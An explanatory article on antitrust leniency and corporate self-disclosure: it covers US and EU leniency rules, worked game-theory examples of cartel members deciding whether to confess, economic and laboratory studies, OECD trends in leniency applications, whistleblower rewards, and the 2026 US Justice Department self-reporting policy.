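The Division had offered leniency since 1978, but prosecutors could choose to refuse it, and a company could qualify only before an investigation began. In 1993 the Division made immunity automatic for companies that reported before an investigation and met the conditions. It also created the route for companies that apply after an investigation has begun, and promised to protect cooperating staff of companies that qualified automatically. Applications rose sharply afterwards.

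A company has more reason to confess when leniency is certain. Suppose a cartel member faces a fine of 100 and a detection probability of 0.2, so staying silent costs it 20 on average. If prosecutors grant immunity to only half of the companies that confess and the rest pay the full fine, confessing costs 50 on average, and the company does better to stay silent. If confessing reliably brings immunity, it costs the company nothing in fines.

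Under the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy*, the Antitrust Division judges each application by the rules in force when the company received its marker, so a later policy change cannot hurt a company that has already come forward. Antitrust also keeps its own rules, while the department's March 2026 policy on corporate self-disclosure sets standard ones for every other kind of corporate crime, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*.

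### The European sliding scale

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, also reserves full immunity for the first company. Under its 2006 leniency notice, that company must supply evidence that lets the Commission carry out a targeted inspection or prove the infringement. Later companies can receive reduced fines if their evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. The first of them receives a reduction of 30 to 50 percent, the second 20 to 30 percent, and any others up to 20 percent.

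When the Commission fined a group of truck makers in 2016, the five companies that settled with it received very different treatment.

| Company | Reduction for leniency | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| MAN | 100 percent | None |
| Volvo/Renault | 40 percent | €670 million |
| Daimler | 30 percent | €1,009 million |
| Iveco | 10 percent | €495 million |
| DAF | None | €753 million |

MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The other fines included a 10 percent discount for settling. They also reflected each company's sales, so Daimler paid the most despite a large reduction for leniency.

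The Commission denies immunity to a company that coerced others, but not to one that only led the cartel. It fines companies and does not imprison individuals, so its leniency does not itself offer protection from prison. Some EU countries, however, can prosecute individuals under national law.

### Two firms deciding whether to confess

Suppose two firms in a cartel have a 20% chance of being caught if both stay silent, and each would then be fined 100. Each expects another 60 in profit from the cartel, but both lose it once either confesses. The first to confess pays no fine, and the other pays 100. If both decide to confess, each has an equal chance of being first. The table shows what one firm can expect, depending on what the other does.

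| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| This firm stays silent | 40 | −100 |
| This firm confesses | 0 | −50 on average |

When both firms stay silent, each earns 60 and expects to pay 0.2 × 100, or 20, in fines, which leaves 40. This assumes that firms keep the 60 even if they are caught. If they lost it, mutual silence would be worth 28 to each, and they would still face the same choice.

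If a firm is sure that the other will stay silent, it should do the same, because 40 is better than 0. If it is sure that the other will confess, it should confess too, because an average loss of 50 is better than a certain loss of 100. The outcomes where both stay silent and where both confess are therefore stable, and neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. The cartel can survive under leniency as long as its members trust each other to stay silent.

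In this example, a firm does better to confess if it thinks the other firm is more than about 44 percent likely to confess. A new chief executive at the other firm, or a rumour that it has hired antitrust lawyers, might create that much doubt.

With a detection probability of 0.7, mutual silence gives each firm a profit of 60 minus an expected fine of 70, or −10. Confessing is better whatever the other firm does. It gives 0 instead of −10 if the other stays silent, and an average of −50 instead of −100 if the other confesses. Both firms therefore confess and lose an average of 50 each, when mutual silence would have lost them only 10. Confessing becomes the better response to a silent partner once the detection probability passes 0.6, where the expected fine equals the profit from continuing.

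Leniency works best when the antitrust authority can also catch cartels without a confession. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority has to keep investigating even when many firms confess.

The first-applicant rule pressures firms to confess because a firm that waits could lose its chance at immunity to another. If the authority gave immunity to every member that confessed, even after another had done so, no firm would have a reason to go first. Each could stay silent and collect its profits, knowing that it could still escape the fine by confessing after another firm did.

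The European scale falls between these two. If a firm that confesses second can still get half off its fine, it pays 50 instead of 100. It then does better to confess first only if it thinks there is more than about a 62 percent chance that the other firm will confess. The discount weakens the pressure to confess first, but it may give the Commission a second witness, who can decide a case if the first company was only marginally involved in the cartel.

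### How leniency could encourage cartels

The two firms in the example have already formed a cartel, but leniency can also influence whether companies form one. *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models both the decision to form a cartel and the decision to report it. It finds that a reduced fine can make collusion cheaper, because companies planning a cartel expect to use the discount if the authority investigates them.

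Suppose the authority investigates half of all cartels and can prove 60 percent of those cases without a confession. If the fine is 100, a member expects to pay 0.5 × 0.6 × 100, or 30, so companies that would each gain 25 from a cartel don't form one. Now suppose the authority offers a fine of 40 to any company that confesses after an investigation opens. Each member would accept, because its expected fine at that stage is otherwise 0.6 × 100, or 60. But the offer lowers the expected fine for joining a cartel to 0.5 × 40, or 20, so the same companies now form one.

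Companies that would gain 50 each, however, would form a cartel with or without leniency. Offering leniency helps the authority stop that cartel, because confessions let it prove every case it investigates instead of 60 percent of them. Motta and Polo conclude that leniency can be worth having when an authority lacks the resources to deter cartels by investigation alone. Leniency ends more cartels and makes investigations cheaper, but it risks encouraging a few cartels that would not otherwise have formed.

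They also find that leniency should remain available after an investigation opens. In their model, a company that chose to join a cartel has no reason to report it the next day, because nothing has changed since it joined. An investigation can give it a reason by making a conviction more likely. This supports the Division's 1993 decision to accept later applicants, although real companies also have reasons to report earlier, such as a falling-out with other members or a change of management.

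Their warning applies most strongly to schemes that reduce the fine for everyone who confesses. If only the first company escapes and the rest pay in full, the average discount shrinks as the cartel grows. In a five-member cartel where all try to confess, one pays nothing and four pay 100, so the average fine is 80. If half of cartels are investigated, the expected fine when joining is 40, higher than the 30 without leniency. In a two-member cartel, the average is 50 and the expected fine is 25, so leniency still makes collusion slightly cheaper.

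### Paying the first to confess

*Divide et Impera* (Spagnolo, 2004) examines how leniency can prevent cartels by making members trust each other less. Even without leniency, members are tempted to cheat, because a firm that has agreed to charge a high price can secretly undercut it and take customers from the other members until they notice.

Suppose one of the two firms could make a quick profit of 50 by undercutting the other. Without leniency, it would still be liable for having taken part in the cartel, so with a detection probability of 0.2 it would expect to pay 20 and keep 30. That is less than the 40 it gets from sticking to the cartel and staying silent, so it does not cheat. With leniency, it can undercut the other firm and confess at the same time, keeping the full 50, so it does better to betray the cartel. If both firms foresee this, they may never form a cartel.

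Leniency can deter cartels in this way even if it only cancels a fine. Spagnolo identifies two further ways. Reporting can protect a firm that cheats on the cartel from punishment by its former partners, and the possibility that a member will report makes joining a cartel riskier. In Motta and Polo's analysis, the discount lowers the fines that cartel members expect, while in Spagnolo's it makes betrayal more profitable. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the discount, who can get it and how tempting it is to cheat.

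Spagnolo's more radical proposal is to pay the first firm that reports out of the others' fines. In the two-firm example, a firm that confessed alone would receive 100 instead of 0. At a detection probability of 0.2, mutual silence is worth 40 to each firm, so either could gain 60 by confessing. Mutual silence would therefore no longer be stable, and a reward of just over 40 would be enough to have this effect. Spagnolo finds that a well-designed programme of this kind could in principle deter cartels completely with limited fines.

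Two firms might respond by forming a cartel to report it and split the reward. They would gain nothing from the authority if the reward were no larger than the fine on the firm that didn't report. For example, if both were 100, one firm would receive 100 and the other would pay 100. Adding public funds to the fines to pay a larger reward would remove this safeguard.

False accusations are harder to prevent, because a company that could earn 100 by reporting a rival might describe a casual conversation as an agreement. The authority would need to check the evidence carefully, and a jury might distrust a witness whose employer profits from a conviction. Many people would also object to paying a company that had spent years overcharging its customers. Neither the US policy nor the Commission's notice pays companies to confess.

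### When the victims can sue

A company with immunity from prosecution can still face lawsuits from its customers. In the United States, victims of a cartel can normally recover three times their loss, and each member can be liable for the harm the whole cartel caused. A confession gives victims a reason to sue and may help them prove their case.

Suppose each of the two firms has overcharged its own customers by 30, so each would owe them 90 in triple damages if the cartel were discovered. This example ignores each firm's liability for the other's customers. With a detection probability of 0.7, a silent firm expects to lose 0.7 × 190, or 133, in the fine and damages, which leaves it with −73 after its profit of 60. A firm that confessed alone would escape the fine but still owe its customers 90. If each firm expects the other to stay silent, both do better to stay silent, although confession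 was the better choice at the same detection probability when there were no lawsuits.

Congress responded in the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004. A company that has leniency and cooperates satisfactorily with the victims owes them only their actual loss on its own share of the trade. In the example, confessing alone would then cost the firm 30 instead of 90. Since −30 is better than −73, the firm again does better to confess whatever the other does. The other members remain liable for triple damages on the cartel's whole trade, so the victims can still recover from them what the confessing firm no longer has to pay.

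The EU addressed the same problem in a 2014 directive on damages claims. A company with immunity normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers. It owes the cartel's other victims only if they cannot get full compensation from the other members. Courts also cannot order anyone to disclose the statement in which a company confessed to the authority, so claimants cannot count on having it as evidence.

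Neither reform eliminates the cost of damages. A company with large sales and a low risk of detection may still find it cheaper to stay silent, especially if customers in several countries can sue it. The US also requires a company that accepts immunity to make restitution to its victims.

### Rewards for individual whistleblowers

An employee who knows about a cartel doesn't pay the company's fine or lose its profits, but she may lose her job if she reports the cartel. Leniency gives her nothing if she has committed no crime, as Bloomberg Government's *How to Know When to Use DOJ’s Antitrust Whistleblower Program* points out. The Antitrust Division began offering rewards to such people in July 2025, in partnership with the US Postal Service.

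Under the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program*, a whistleblower may qualify for a reward if she voluntarily provides original information that leads to fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million. The reward is usually 15 to 30 percent of the amount recovered, but the Antitrust Division can decide not to pay. The federal Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act prohibits employers from retaliating against workers who report antitrust crimes, though it may not protect someone who planned or initiated the crime.

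A whistleblower cannot earn a reward just for repeating a newspaper story or a government report, unless she was its source. The authorities must also have first received her information after the agreement that set up the programme, according to NYU's *Whistleblowers Receive New Pathway for Reporting* (2025). These rules stop people from claiming money for what prosecutors already knew.

A person who took part in the cartel can also qualify if she did not coerce anyone and was not clearly the leader or originator. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces New Whistleblower Reward Program* (2025), she can generally apply for individual leniency at the same time. So she might both avoid prison and receive a payment. This resembles Spagnolo's reward for the first to confess, but the money goes to a person instead of a company and is only a fraction of the fine.

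The Justice Department announced the first award on 29 January 2026 in *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. A whistleblower would receive $1 million for information about EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles. EBLOCK had bought another auction company in November 2020. Employees at the acquired company were giving a buyer access to rivals' confidential bids, agreeing with it on the most that either would bid, and splitting the profits. They also used software to place fake bids in the names of real dealerships, which pushed up the prices honest buyers paid.

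EBLOCK did not act immediately to stop the conduct, which continued until February 2022. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which postpones the charges while the company meets certain conditions. The reward was just over 30 percent of the fine.

Whistleblowers can lead a company to confess even if most employees never report anything. Suppose fifteen employees know about the two-firm cartel, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If a single report is enough to convict, the detection probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.63. Above 0.6, confessing is the better choice whatever the other firm does. The companies could respond by telling fewer people, but a cartel that covers many products and regions may be hard to run if only two or three people know about it.

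Omeed Assefi, then the Division's deputy head for criminal enforcement, said when he announced the award that "the race is faster now". Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* reports that Daniel Glad, the Division's acting director of criminal enforcement, described "another lane in the leniency race: insider versus company". Glad expected companies to seek leniency sooner and improve their internal checks. These are officials' predictions about their own programme, and one award is not enough evidence to tell whether companies have begun to confess earlier.

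An employee's report can also take away the company's chance of immunity. Once the Division has heard about the cartel from an employee, the company can no longer get Type A leniency, and its staff lose their guaranteed protection. The company can still apply for Type B, unless the employee has handed over enough evidence to convict it. The lawyer at the cement company therefore has to worry that a colleague, as well as the other producer, might report first. If an employee who would once have told the lawyer about the cartel now goes straight to the government for the reward, the lawyer may not learn of it until it is too late to apply.

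## Has antitrust leniency uncovered or prevented more cartels?

In 2001, Scott Hammond, a senior official in the US Antitrust Division, said that leniency applications had risen more than tenfold since the 1993 reform. He also said that over five years the Division had detected and prosecuted more violations through leniency than through search warrants, secret recordings and informants combined. Companies were clearly confessing, but this doesn't show that the number of cartels was falling. Some applicants reported cartels that the Division was already investigating, so not every application uncovered a new one. Discoveries can also rise because companies are forming more cartels, a possibility that Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) raise in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*.

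A fall in discoveries is just as hard to interpret, because companies may be forming fewer cartels or the authority may have become worse at finding them.

### The timing of discoveries

Suppose a country has 100 cartels. Each year 20 new ones form, the authority discovers 10 percent of existing cartels, and another 10 percent collapse undetected. The authority therefore discovers 10 a year, and the number of cartels stays at 100. The table shows what would happen if the detection probability, the number of new cartels, or both changed.

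| Change | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries a year in the long run | Cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Detection doubles to 20 percent | 20 | 13 | 67 |
| Detection doubles and new cartels fall to 10 a year | 20 | 7 | 33 |
| Detection doubles and new cartels rise to 30 a year | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Detection halves to 5 percent | 5 | 7 | 133 |

An authority that discovers only 7 cartels a year might have cut the total number of cartels to 33 or let it grow to 133. Discoveries in the first year distinguish the two cases. If detection has improved, discoveries jump at once because the authority is searching among cartels that formed under the old rules, then fall as those cartels end and fewer new ones form. If detection has worsened, discoveries drop immediately.

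Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied the 1993 reform by building a model of how cartels behave. He applied it to every cartel indictment and information (a charge brought without a grand jury) that US prosecutors issued from 1985 to 2005. If leniency improves both detection and deterrence, discoveries should rise soon after the reform and then decline.

Cartel discoveries did rise to a peak after 1993 and then fall. Miller's statistical tests are consistent with leniency having improved both detection and deterrence. In the example above, if detection doubled and companies kept forming 20 cartels a year, discoveries would settle at 13 a year. If discoveries returned to the original 10 with detection still doubled, companies would be forming only 15 cartels a year. A lasting surge would have been more worrying, because it could have meant that reduced penalties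 for confessing were attracting companies into cartels, as Motta and Polo warned.

Miller's conclusion depends on the reform being the main thing that changed. He studied one country before and after one reform, so a shift in the economy or in sentencing at about the same time could have produced part of the pattern. His conclusion also depends on the improvement in detection lasting. Suppose the detection probability doubles to 20 percent, the number of cartels falls to 67, and companies then learn to hide their agreements, returning the probability to 10 percent. The authority would discover about 7 cartels the next year, fewer than before the reform, even though companies were forming as many as ever.

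Brenner's 2009 study of the European Commission's first leniency programme, which began in 1996, was less encouraging. Brenner examined cartel cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no increase in the number of cartels detected after the programme began, and no evidence that it had made collusion harder.

Brenner also looked at how long detected cartels had lasted. If leniency makes collusion harder, the least stable cartels should collapse first, so the average duration of the cartels the Commission detects should initially rise. For example, if half of detected cartels last four years and half last twelve, the average is eight. If leniency breaks up all the short-lived ones, the average rises to twelve, even though fewer cartels remain. Brenner found no such increase.

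The American and European results can both be right, because the programmes differed. The Commission made an important revision to its rules in 2002, and Brenner's data end in 2003, too soon to show much of the revision's effect. Ormosi later estimated that leniency had at least a small effect on detection in the EU.

In *Cartels and Leniency*, Spagnolo and Marvão review this research and describe leniency as a powerful way to get companies to report. They also warn that authorities could abuse it. An authority that reduced sanctions for successful applicants could win many convictions while deterring fewer cartels, and it might not notice the drop in deterrence if it judged itself by its convictions.

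### Cartels in the laboratory

Researchers can count every cartel in a laboratory market, including those that nobody reports. Hinloopen and Soetevent put 156 students at the University of Amsterdam into 52 groups of three, who played together for at least 20 rounds. Each player acted as a company with costs of 100 and chose a price between 101 and 110. The lowest price won the whole market, and players who tied for it split the profit. If all three charged 110, each earned 3.33 points, but a player who undercut the others at 109 earned 9. Competition should push the price down to 101.

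A cartel formed only if all three players pressed a button to discuss prices. They then had one minute to agree on a price, but they didn't have to charge it.

Some groups could not discuss prices, and others could do so freely. In a third set, a cartel had a 15 percent chance of being detected each round, and if it was, every member paid a fine of 10 percent of that round's revenue. A fourth set faced the same fines, but members could also apply for leniency after seeing the market price. The first member to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid the full amount. Reporting cost one point, which represented legal fees.

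| Rules | Groups | Rounds with a cartel | Rounds with a price above 101 | Cartels that a member undercut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 12 | – | 47% | – |
| Discussion allowed | 13 | 47% | 60% | 72% |
| Discussion with fines | 13 | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Discussion with fines and leniency | 14 | 13% | 16% | 97% |

Fines cut the number of cartels by almost half, and leniency halved it again. Leniency also lowered prices substantially, whereas fines alone had no clear effect on them.

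Players facing leniency asked to discuss prices about as often as players facing only fines. Fewer cartels formed under leniency because groups more often had a member who refused, and one refusal was enough to stop the other two members. About 10 percent of players under leniency never agreed to talk, while everyone under the other conditions agreed at least once, though that difference could be due to chance.

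Most of the cartels in every version agreed to charge the maximum of 110. With leniency, however, a member almost always undercut the agreed price, and somebody reported 78 percent of the cartels. None survived for more than one round. This probably helps explain why prices fell more than the number of cartels alone would suggest. With fines only, at least 23 percent of rounds had a high price but no discussion, perhaps because players were still keeping to an earlier agreement. With leniency, the figure was at most 16 percent.

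These results support Spagnolo's theory that leniency makes betrayal more attractive, but the players did not always choose the most profitable option. A player who undercut at 109 risked a fine of 10.9 points, so with a 15 percent chance of detection his expected loss was about 1.6 points even if nobody else reported. Reporting first would have reduced that loss to 1 point. Yet only 51 percent of the players who won the market by undercutting applied for leniency.

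Others reported when they had little to gain. In 24 cases a player kept to the agreed price and sold nothing because another player had undercut it. In 37 percent of those cases the player paid a point to report the cartel, even though they had no revenue that round that could be fined. Some may just have wanted to punish the player who undercut them. Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves out this motive.

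An earlier experiment, *Blowing the Whistle* by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), had players set prices only once. A player who reported had no future cooperation to lose, which may have made leniency look more effective than it would be in a lasting cartel. All the members who reported shared the fine reduction, so there was no advantage in being first. Reporting was also free, so a player who had been undercut could easily use it to punish the others. But players could talk for ten minutes about anything they liked, which is closer to how real cartels operate than exchanging price ranges for one minute.

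Laboratory studies generally find that leniency reduces the number of cartels, but in some of them the cartels that still formed charged higher prices when leniency was available. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, found that antitrust enforcement without leniency also reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices that the remaining ones charged.

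Reducing the number of cartels can still leave customers worse off if the remaining cartels overcharge more. Suppose 40 markets have cartels that each overcharge by 4. A policy that reduces the number of cartels to 30 but raises the overcharge to 6 increases the total overcharge from 160 to 180. One possible reason for higher prices is that the policy mainly discourages cartels whose members don't trust each other. The cartels that remain may be the ones best able to keep prices high.

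The Amsterdam experiment also left out two ways in which leniency could backfire. First, Hinloopen and Soetevent designed the discounts so that a group could not profit by repeatedly forming a cartel and reporting it, which means the experiment cannot show whether a more generous programme would encourage cartels. If all three members charged 110 and all reported, each earned an average of 0.5 points a round, compared with about 2.8 if all stayed silent. Second, the detection probability stayed at 15 percent, whereas a real authority busy with confessions might search less for cartels itself. The players were also students who earned an average of €14.40 and faced no risk of prison or customer lawsuits.

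### Applications since 2015

The early surge in leniency applications did not last. Applications fell by 64 percent between 2015 and 2020, according to *OECD Competition Trends 2022*, which compiles figures from competition authorities. They fell by 70.5 percent in Europe and 68.6 percent in the Americas. Of the 39 jurisdictions that had received any applications and supplied complete figures, 28 received fewer in 2020 than in 2015. However, the totals depend heavily on a few authorities, because four jurisdictions received 53 percent of all applications.

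Later figures, which run to 2024, come from the OECD's *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights* and exclude leniency applications to the US authorities. Multiplying the yearly changes together gives an approximate level for each year.

| Year | Change in leniency applications | Applications (2015 = 100) | Change in cartel investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 | +14% |
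| 2017 | −10% | 75 | −4% |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 | −13% |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 | −3% |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 | −21% |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 | −10% |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 | +11% |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 | −4% |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 | +20% |

Leniency applications fell most in 2020, when the pandemic limited surprise inspections, known as dawn raids. Dawn raids fell by 64 percent that year, so companies had less reason to fear discovery. But applications had already fallen by about a third before the pandemic. By 2023 they had recovered much of the loss, and then they fell again.

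Maria Jaspers, the European Commission's director for cartels, said on a podcast that leniency applications to the Commission have recovered, according to Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*. The law firm's account gives no application counts, so readers can't tell from it how large the recovery is or whether applications are back to their 2015 level. Jaspers also said that high numbers are not a goal in themselves, and that leniency was now bringing in the kind of cases the Commission wants.

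A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) attributes 11 percent of the antitrust cases that authorities decided in 2025 to an applicant for immunity or leniency, 32 percent to a complaint, 25 percent to the authority's own work and 3 percent to a whistleblower. The origin of the other 29 percent is unknown. These percentages cover every kind of antitrust case, including abuse of a dominant position, for which a company would not normally seek leniency. The share that starts with an applicant can be much higher among cartel cases alone. Applicants started two of the Commission's three cartel cases that year and all three of the UK's.

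The same survey counted 26 decided cases that had begun with a leniency application, up from 21 in 2024. These figures are a poor guide to how willing companies are to apply now, because the average investigation lasted 948 days and many of the applications probably date from 2022 or 2023.

### Why applications fell

In January 2026 the French competition authority published a survey of more than 60 competition law practitioners, which LexBlog summarises. Of those who responded, 93 percent said the risk of victims suing still discourages companies from applying for leniency, even though the law already gives a company with full immunity some protection. Two-thirds favoured protecting such a company from damages claims whenever the victims could recover their losses from the other cartel members. Some objected that a company could then use leniency to damage its competitors, which would have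 to pay the victims and could recover nothing from the company that confessed.

The lawyers are well placed to know what worries their clients, but the survey also reports that French applications have risen by an average of 45 percent a year since 2020. The risk of damages claims may reduce the number of applications, but it did not stop that growth.

The OECD tested this explanation by checking when the 20 jurisdictions with the most applications, nine of them in Europe, had introduced private damages claims. In most of the European ones, applications declined after private claims became possible, often faster than before. But most of the jurisdictions outside Europe had allowed such claims since before 2005, and applications fell in many of them from about 2014 as well. Applications also declined in the United States without any recent change in private enforcement. Damages claims may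 have contributed to the fall in Europe, but they cannot fully explain the overall decline.

A company that applies to the Commission often also has to apply separately to other authorities, inside and outside the EU, according to Freshfields. Ten more of the jurisdictions in the OECD's data adopted leniency programmes during the decade, which may have added to the work. This could help explain a gradual decline, but not the 58 percent rise in 2023, because companies still had no single place to apply.

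Having many programmes can also increase the number of applications. The French respondents listed an application to another authority among the main reasons for applying in France. A company that has already confessed to the European or US authorities has less to lose by confessing in France, and more to lose if another cartel member confesses there first. A single worldwide cartel may therefore account for many of the applications in the OECD's total. A few large international cases around 2015 could have raised the starting point, so that applications later fell more sharply than the number of cartels reported.

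Another possibility is that companies became less afraid of being caught. The OECD reports that new cartel investigations fell by about a third over the decade. One explanation it discusses is that authorities relied too heavily on leniency and moved staff away from their own efforts to find cartels. That could also reduce confessions, because cartel members who trust each other can safely stay silent when detection is unlikely, as in the earlier two-firm example.

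The yearly figures don't clearly support this account, because applications fell first. They dropped by 17 percent in 2016, while investigations rose by 14 percent. Applications also lead to investigations, so a fall in applications can cause a fall in investigations. In 2023 applications rose sharply while investigations barely changed, then in 2024 investigations rose by 20 percent. A better measure of the risk to companies would count only investigations that began without an applicant.

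The Commission has acted on the assumption that the risk of detection matters. After applications fell, it began searching for cartels more actively, using public data, an anonymous tool for whistleblowers, and companies' statements to investors. About half of its current cartel investigations began without a leniency application, and it intends to keep roughly that balance. It attributes the recovery in applications partly to changes that made applying easier, such as an online portal and published answers to common questions. Freshfields doubts that these changes alone explain the recovery, because they hardly affect the decision whether to confess.

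The French survey supports the emphasis on detection. Respondents ranked fine reductions as the strongest incentive to apply, closely followed by the opening of an investigation, dawn raids and the perceived risk of detection. They thought mistrust among cartel members was only moderately likely to prompt an application. This fits poorly with theories that present leniency mainly as a race between suspicious partners. But companies may worry about their partners mostly once an investigation has begun, which would make it hard for a lawyer to separate the effect of mistrust from that of the investigation.

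LexBlog attributes part of the French increase to procedural reforms that the authority introduced in December 2023. Those reforms may have helped recently, but they cannot explain growth that began three years earlier. Part of the increase may also be a return to normal, because it started from 2020, when applications had collapsed in many countries.

Applications may also have fallen because there were fewer cartels to report. The decline followed some very large penalties, including the Commission's fines on the truck makers in 2016, which may have deterred other companies from colluding. The OECD considers this possible but cannot observe it in its data. Another explanation it lists is that applications naturally rise after a country introduces leniency and then fall as the programme matures. Miller found a similar pattern in the United States after 1993.

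The worldwide fall is weaker evidence of deterrence than the American pattern was. Miller could compare the years before and after a single reform, while the countries in the OECD's data introduced their programmes at different times, mostly between 2000 and 2010. Older programmes also tended to receive more applications than newer ones in the OECD's earlier figures. Applications more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting drop in the number of cartels, unless companies were reporting old cartels they had kept quiet about during the pandemic.

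US cartel fines came to only $1.6 million in 2025, from ten cases. That was the lowest total in recent memory, according to the *Global antitrust enforcement report*. A low total establishes little by itself, because American companies may have formed fewer cartels in earlier years, or prosecutors may have missed more of them or pursued smaller ones. Several competition authorities have done one-off studies of how many cartels they deter, but none has measured deterrence regularly enough to track it from year to year.

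## What does the US Justice Department offer companies that report themselves, and do they come forward?

On 10 March 2026, the US Justice Department adopted a single policy for companies that report their own crimes. It covers offences such as bribery and fraud, and excludes only the antitrust crimes covered by the Antitrust Division's own leniency programme. Until then, a company's terms depended on which part of the department handled its case. The new policy replaced the separate policies of the National Security Division, the environmental prosecutors and the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, among others. According to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the older policies typically offered companies fewer benefits or carried more risk.

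The policy rewards voluntary self-disclosure, which means a company reports its own misconduct to prosecutors before the matter is known or anyone compels it to. The policy doesn't reserve a reward for the first company to confess. Many of these crimes involve only one company, so there is often no partner who could confess first. The company's risk is that prosecutors will hear about the crime from someone else.

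### The three routes

Suppose a maker of hospital equipment discovers that its sales staff in one country have been bribing officials to win contracts, earning the company $20 million in profit, and that the US Sentencing Guidelines, the rules for calculating federal fines, give a range of $40 million to $80 million for the offence. Under the Justice Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, the case could end in three ways.

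The best outcome is a declination, a decision not to charge the company despite evidence of an offence. The department promises one if the company disclosed the misconduct voluntarily, cooperated fully, fixed the problem promptly, and faces no aggravating circumstances, such as a recent criminal record. The company pays no fine, but it must give up the $20 million and compensate any victims.

The second route is for a company that cooperated and fixed the problem but still falls short of a declination, either because it reported in good faith but too late or because there are aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors then offer a non-prosecution agreement, under which they bring no charges as long as the company keeps its promises. The agreement lasts less than three years and does not require an independent monitor. Prosecutors also take 50 to 75 percent off the bottom of the fine range, so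 the equipment maker would pay $10 million to $20 million. They can refuse a non-prosecution agreement if the aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or there are several.

In all other cases prosecutors decide the resolution's form and length and how much the company pays. Under the Criminal Division's May 2025 policy, the model for the new one, this third route covered companies that had never reported and those that had reported but cooperated poorly, and it capped their discount at 50 percent. The department's summary of the 2026 policy gives no percentage for this group.

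Penalty discounts for companies that didn't report themselves have varied widely. The software company SAP received 40 percent off because it cooperated immediately and preserved important evidence. The commodity trader Trafigura received only 10 percent because it was slow and failed to preserve evidence, according to the Justice Department's November 2024 post *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement*.

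| Outcome for the equipment maker | Profit given up | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | $20 million | None | $20 million |
| Near miss, 75 percent off | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Near miss, 50 percent off | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Discretionary, 50 percent off | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Discretionary, 10 percent off | $20 million | $36 million | $56 million |
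| Discretionary, top of the range | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |

These totals leave out legal fees and compensation for victims. On these figures, a company that reports too late could pay the same as one that never reported but cooperated very well once caught. The late reporter would still get a shorter agreement and an assurance that it won't have a monitor.

### What counts as voluntary and timely

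The May 2025 version of the Justice Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* sets five conditions for a voluntary disclosure. The company must report the misconduct to the department, and the department must not already know of it. The company must not have had an existing duty to tell the department. It must report before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or a government investigation, and within a "reasonably prompt time" after learning of the misconduct. The company has the burden of proving that it reported promptly.

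A company can fail the second condition without knowing it. AAR, an aviation company, reported foreign bribery before learning that the government already knew. Foreign media had reported irregularities and an independent source had alerted the department, so prosecutors did not treat AAR's report as voluntary. In December 2024, AAR received a 45 percent reduction in its penalty instead of a declination (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, *The Disclosure Calculus*, 2026).

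The equipment maker therefore can't be certain what it will get for reporting itself. If there is a 20 percent chance that prosecutors already know about the bribes, it would pay $22 million to $24 million on average, compared with $20 million if it were sure of a declination.

The Justice Department sets no fixed deadline for a timely report, unlike the ten-day limit for pilots. In 2023 a Fraud Section official, Andrew Gentin, said prosecutors had treated most disclosures made within about six months as timely. The chemical company Albemarle waited about nine months after obtaining evidence of misconduct, and prosecutors decided this was too long. It still received a non-prosecution agreement and a 45 percent discount, which the department described at the time as the highest ever.

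A flexible reporting deadline gives companies time to investigate bribery in several countries. But a company that has spent seven months investigating doesn't know whether it still qualifies for reduced penalties, and may stay silent as a result. The department tries to avoid this by encouraging companies to report before they finish investigating.

Under the 2026 policy, the company also generally has to report to the Justice Department itself. A good-faith report to the wrong part of the department still counts, and prosecutors may accept one made only to a regulator or a state government.

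### The price of cooperation

A company that reports itself starts with no credit for cooperation and has to earn it. It must disclose all the relevant facts it knows, except those protected by legal privilege, and identify the source of each fact. It must hand over documents held abroad, or show that foreign law prevents this and suggest another way for prosecutors to get the evidence. It must also make staff available for interviews. Covington reports that the 2026 policy extends this requirement to third-party agents, which could be difficult for a company that sells through independent distributors.

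To fix the problem, a company must find out why it happened, discipline those responsible and run an effective compliance programme. It must also keep its business records, including messages staff send through apps that automatically delete them.

Above all, the company has to identify everyone involved, whatever their rank, and provide the evidence about them. Type A antitrust leniency also protects cooperating employees, but here the company earns its declination partly by helping prosecutors charge its staff. An executive who approved the bribes therefore has a strong reason to oppose reporting them, even if reporting would save the company money.

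Since April 2024 the Criminal Division has run a separate pilot programme for individuals who took part in certain corporate crimes. They can receive a non-prosecution agreement if they report themselves, cooperate, return what they gained and pay any compensation owed to victims, according to the Justice Department's *Corporate Enforcement*. This may encourage an executive to come forward, but it doesn't protect her if the company reports her first.

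### When an employee has already complained

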